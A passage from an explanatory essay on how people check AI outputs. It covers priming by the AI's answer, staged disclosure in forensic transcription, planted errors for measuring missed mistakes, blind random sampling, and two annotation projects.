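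People sometimes drop a correct first judgment after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, participants did so 16 per cent of the time in the face experiment and 20 per cent in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. The physicians in the skin disease experiment dropped about a third of their correct first judgments. But people more often made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong first answer against correct advice 41 per cent of the time in the face experiment and 66 per cent in the ten datasets.

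Judging first therefore makes people harder to persuade in both directions. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when shown before the reviews and often changed nobody's opinion when shown after them.

A checker who knows she will see the AI's answer may also put little effort into her own. An employer could discourage this by never showing her the AI's answer on some items, so that she sometimes can't revise her first judgment.

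### Revealing information in stages

Forensic scientists often have several pieces of information that could mislead them. In 2015 Itiel Dror and others proposed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner first studies only the evidence and records a conclusion before learning anything else. She then receives further information in steps and records any change to her conclusion after each one.

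The clerk could first transcribe the voice message knowing nothing about it, then learn that the caller was collecting a parcel, and only then see the software's transcript. If she changed "back" to "bank" at the last step, anyone reading the file would know that the change came from the software's transcript.

Experts who transcribe indistinct recordings for courts work in a similar way. Harrington told the House of Lords committee that they typically start with no information about the case and learn the relevant parts only after writing several drafts. Harrington and the forensic practitioner Richard Rhodes surveyed 28 such experts (Harrington, 2024, *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*). Twenty-four usually write more than one draft, and 20 work with at least one other transcriber. Seven mentioned an "information manager", a separate person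 who controls what the transcribers learn and when.

Thirteen of the 20 who work with others write separate drafts and then merge them. The other seven build on a colleague's draft, which makes verification dependent again. Cost seems to partly explain the difference, since most of those who write separate drafts work in government laboratories, while private firms have to compete on price. In a common compromise, two people independently transcribe the disputed or unclear passages, while one person transcribes the clear passages and another checks that transcript.

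According to Rhodes, transcribing indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times the length of the recording. Ten minutes of audio from a microphone hidden in a car would take 10 to 17 hours to transcribe, not including the time to write the accompanying report.

There is little direct evidence that merging separate drafts gives a more accurate result. Harrington cites a small German test, with only two groups and seven individual experts, in which experts made fewer errors than other listeners and groups of experts did better than individuals. Nobody has shown that merging works better than correcting a colleague's draft, although research on priming gives good reason to expect it.

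Experts also disagree about how much context transcribers should eventually be given. Transcribers who know a recording comes from an aeroplane cockpit can recognise technical terms they would otherwise miss. Fraser and others think it unrealistic to expect reliable transcripts from people with no context. Staged disclosure lets transcribers use the context while keeping a record of what they heard without it. But no research establishes which information helps and which misleads, so the information manager has to rely on judgment.

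### Planted errors

None of these procedures measures how many errors still get through. An employer can estimate this by planting wrong answers among the AI's real ones and counting how many the checkers accept, as Eckman did with housing lists. If they accept 30 out of 50, the estimated undercorrection rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. With 200 planted errors, the margin falls to about 7 points. If the employer also includes answers known to be right, it can estimate the overcorrection rate and use the two rates to calculate the likelihood ratio of an approval.

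The planted errors have to resemble the AI's own, because obvious mistakes make checkers look better than they are. It is best to copy errors the system has made, as Beck and colleagues did with the emissions figures. Someone must also remove the planted errors afterwards, since one left in a medical record or police file could do serious harm.

When a recording is poor, it is hard to know what the speaker said. Harrington proposes testing experts with conversations recorded on two microphones at once, one good and one bad, so that the clear recording supplies the true words. Testers could use the same method to plant errors in a transcript of the bad recording.

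Planted errors may also help identify careless checkers. *Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes a 2026 study in which 77 people used an assistant with errors planted in its answers. It reports that people who missed the errors pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times and often edited the text. If this pattern holds in other work, an employer could look for it without planting errors in every job.

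### Interfaces, warnings and training

Some interfaces show the AI's answer only on request or after a delay, to make people think before they take its advice. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which such designs reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but slowed decisions.

In another of their experiments, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people decide whether to see the AI's answer about each pair of faces. Participants asked for it about 27 per cent of the time, presumably when they were unsure. When they did, they were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, than when it appeared automatically. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

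Interfaces of this kind may change how often people follow advice without making them better at recognising bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this in comparing several ways of presenting an AI's advice. Across all of them, people overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. Part of that gap would arise because an AI is usually right more often than wrong, which gives people more correct advice to override. A design that only makes people more sceptical will increase both figures.

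Warnings take almost no effort, but they are the weakest remedy. Instructions to jurors do not reliably stop a transcript from influencing them, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in the emissions experiment. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier face-matching study in which people used the AI's judgments even after the researchers told them not to.

Training is probably more useful when it changes what people do. In a survey from about 2016, a fifth of forensic speech experts consulted the police's or client's transcript from the beginning. In Harrington and Rhodes's later survey, only one of the 28 did. The two groups were not the same, but the change suggests that knowing about priming can lead people to put the transcript away, which is more reliable than reading it and trying to resist its influence.

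### Two annotation projects

Projects with small budgets can't use every safeguard. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label emotions in Polish texts, then trained smaller models on those labels. To check the labels' reliability, they had two annotators review them on 40 texts, with 24 yes-or-no labels per text. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

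Langner and colleagues then hid the model's labels and had the annotators work from scratch. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 per cent longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

That was a defensible choice if the aim was to correct labels with little effort, and many projects never run a blind trial. But Langner and colleagues also used the annotators' agreement as evidence that the model's labels matched human judgment. On their final measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.82 and 0.80 with the model and 0.79 with each other. The model may have been close to an average reader, or its labels may have influenced both annotators. They don't report how far agreement fell in the blind trial, so we can't tell how much of the agreement to discount. The blind labels would have been better evidence about the model,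 even though there were fewer of them.

*WhoSaidIt*, Duolingo's project on speakers' characteristics, made the opposite choice and collected its annotators' answers first. It saved money by using only one main annotator for each of its 11 languages and relabelling only a small part of its 195,000 texts. An expert reviewed disagreements between the annotators and the model, carried out random audits, and kept the annotator's original label if a case remained ambiguous.

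The project had only one annotator per language, so it could not measure agreement between annotators, and one person's habits may have shaped all the labels in a language. But the labels were to serve as a reference for scoring language models, so keeping them independent of the models mattered more than adding a second annotator who had seen the models' answers.

Showing the AI's answer to the checker is easiest to justify when mistakes are easy to see and nobody will treat the checker's approval as separate evidence. A company tidying its own meeting notes can reasonably show it. Someone scoring a model or preparing a transcript for a court needs judgments from people who haven't seen the AI's answer, even if they can afford only a few.

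### Checking a random sample blind

A compromise is to show most checkers the AI's answers, but have others check a random sample blind. The blind checks give an estimate of how much the AI's answers influenced the other checks.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 yes/no answers, of which 95 per cent are right. In the ordinary check, people see the AI's answer and accept 95 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Blind checkers are right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose they answer a random 1,000 of the questions and the two groups' mistakes are unrelated. We would expect these results:

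| Who agreed with the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 722 | 6 |
| Only the ordinary check | 180 | 24 |
| Only the blind check | 38 | 4 |
| Neither check | 10 | 16 |

Checkers who see the AI's answer agree with it 93 per cent of the time, and blind checkers 77 per cent. Most of the 16-point gap comes from cases where the AI was right and the blind checkers were wrong, so the whole gap should not be counted as harm done by showing the answer.

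To separate the two, a specialist settles the 246 cases in which only one of the checks agreed with the AI, without knowing which answer came from the AI. We can then calculate the extra errors that got through because checkers saw its answers:

extra missed errors = (AI errors caught only by the blind check − AI errors caught only by the ordinary check) / sample size

Here that is (24 − 4) / 1,000, or 2 per cent. Errors that both checks missed don't affect the result, because they would have got through either way. In the 9,000 answers outside the sample, we would expect about 180 extra missed errors. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 28 cases, and the plausible range is about 90 to 270.

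The sample also measures the benefit of showing the answer. The blind check rejected 180 right answers and the ordinary one rejected 38, a difference of 142. A manager can therefore weigh 20 extra missed errors per thousand against 142 fewer false alarms. That may be acceptable for meeting notes but not for medical records. For those, the manager could extend blind checking to the kinds of question where the specialist found the most errors.

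In Langner and colleagues' trial, a blind check took 50 per cent longer. At that rate, checking a tenth of the answers a second time, blind, would add 15 per cent to the checkers' time. Making every check blind instead would add 50 per cent and send the specialist about 2,300 disputes.

The calculation works only if the sampled answers and the blind checkers are both chosen at random. A sample of the answers the AI was least sure about would be a poor guide to the rest. The ordinary checkers should not know which answers will get a second check, because they may take more care with those, as the death-certificate coders probably did when they expected a review.

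Measuring how many mistakes checkers miss takes a larger sample when the AI is very accurate. If 99.5 per cent of its answers are right, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about five errors, too few for a useful estimate. Planting errors is then an easier way to measure the miss rate, provided they are as hard to spot as the AI's own.
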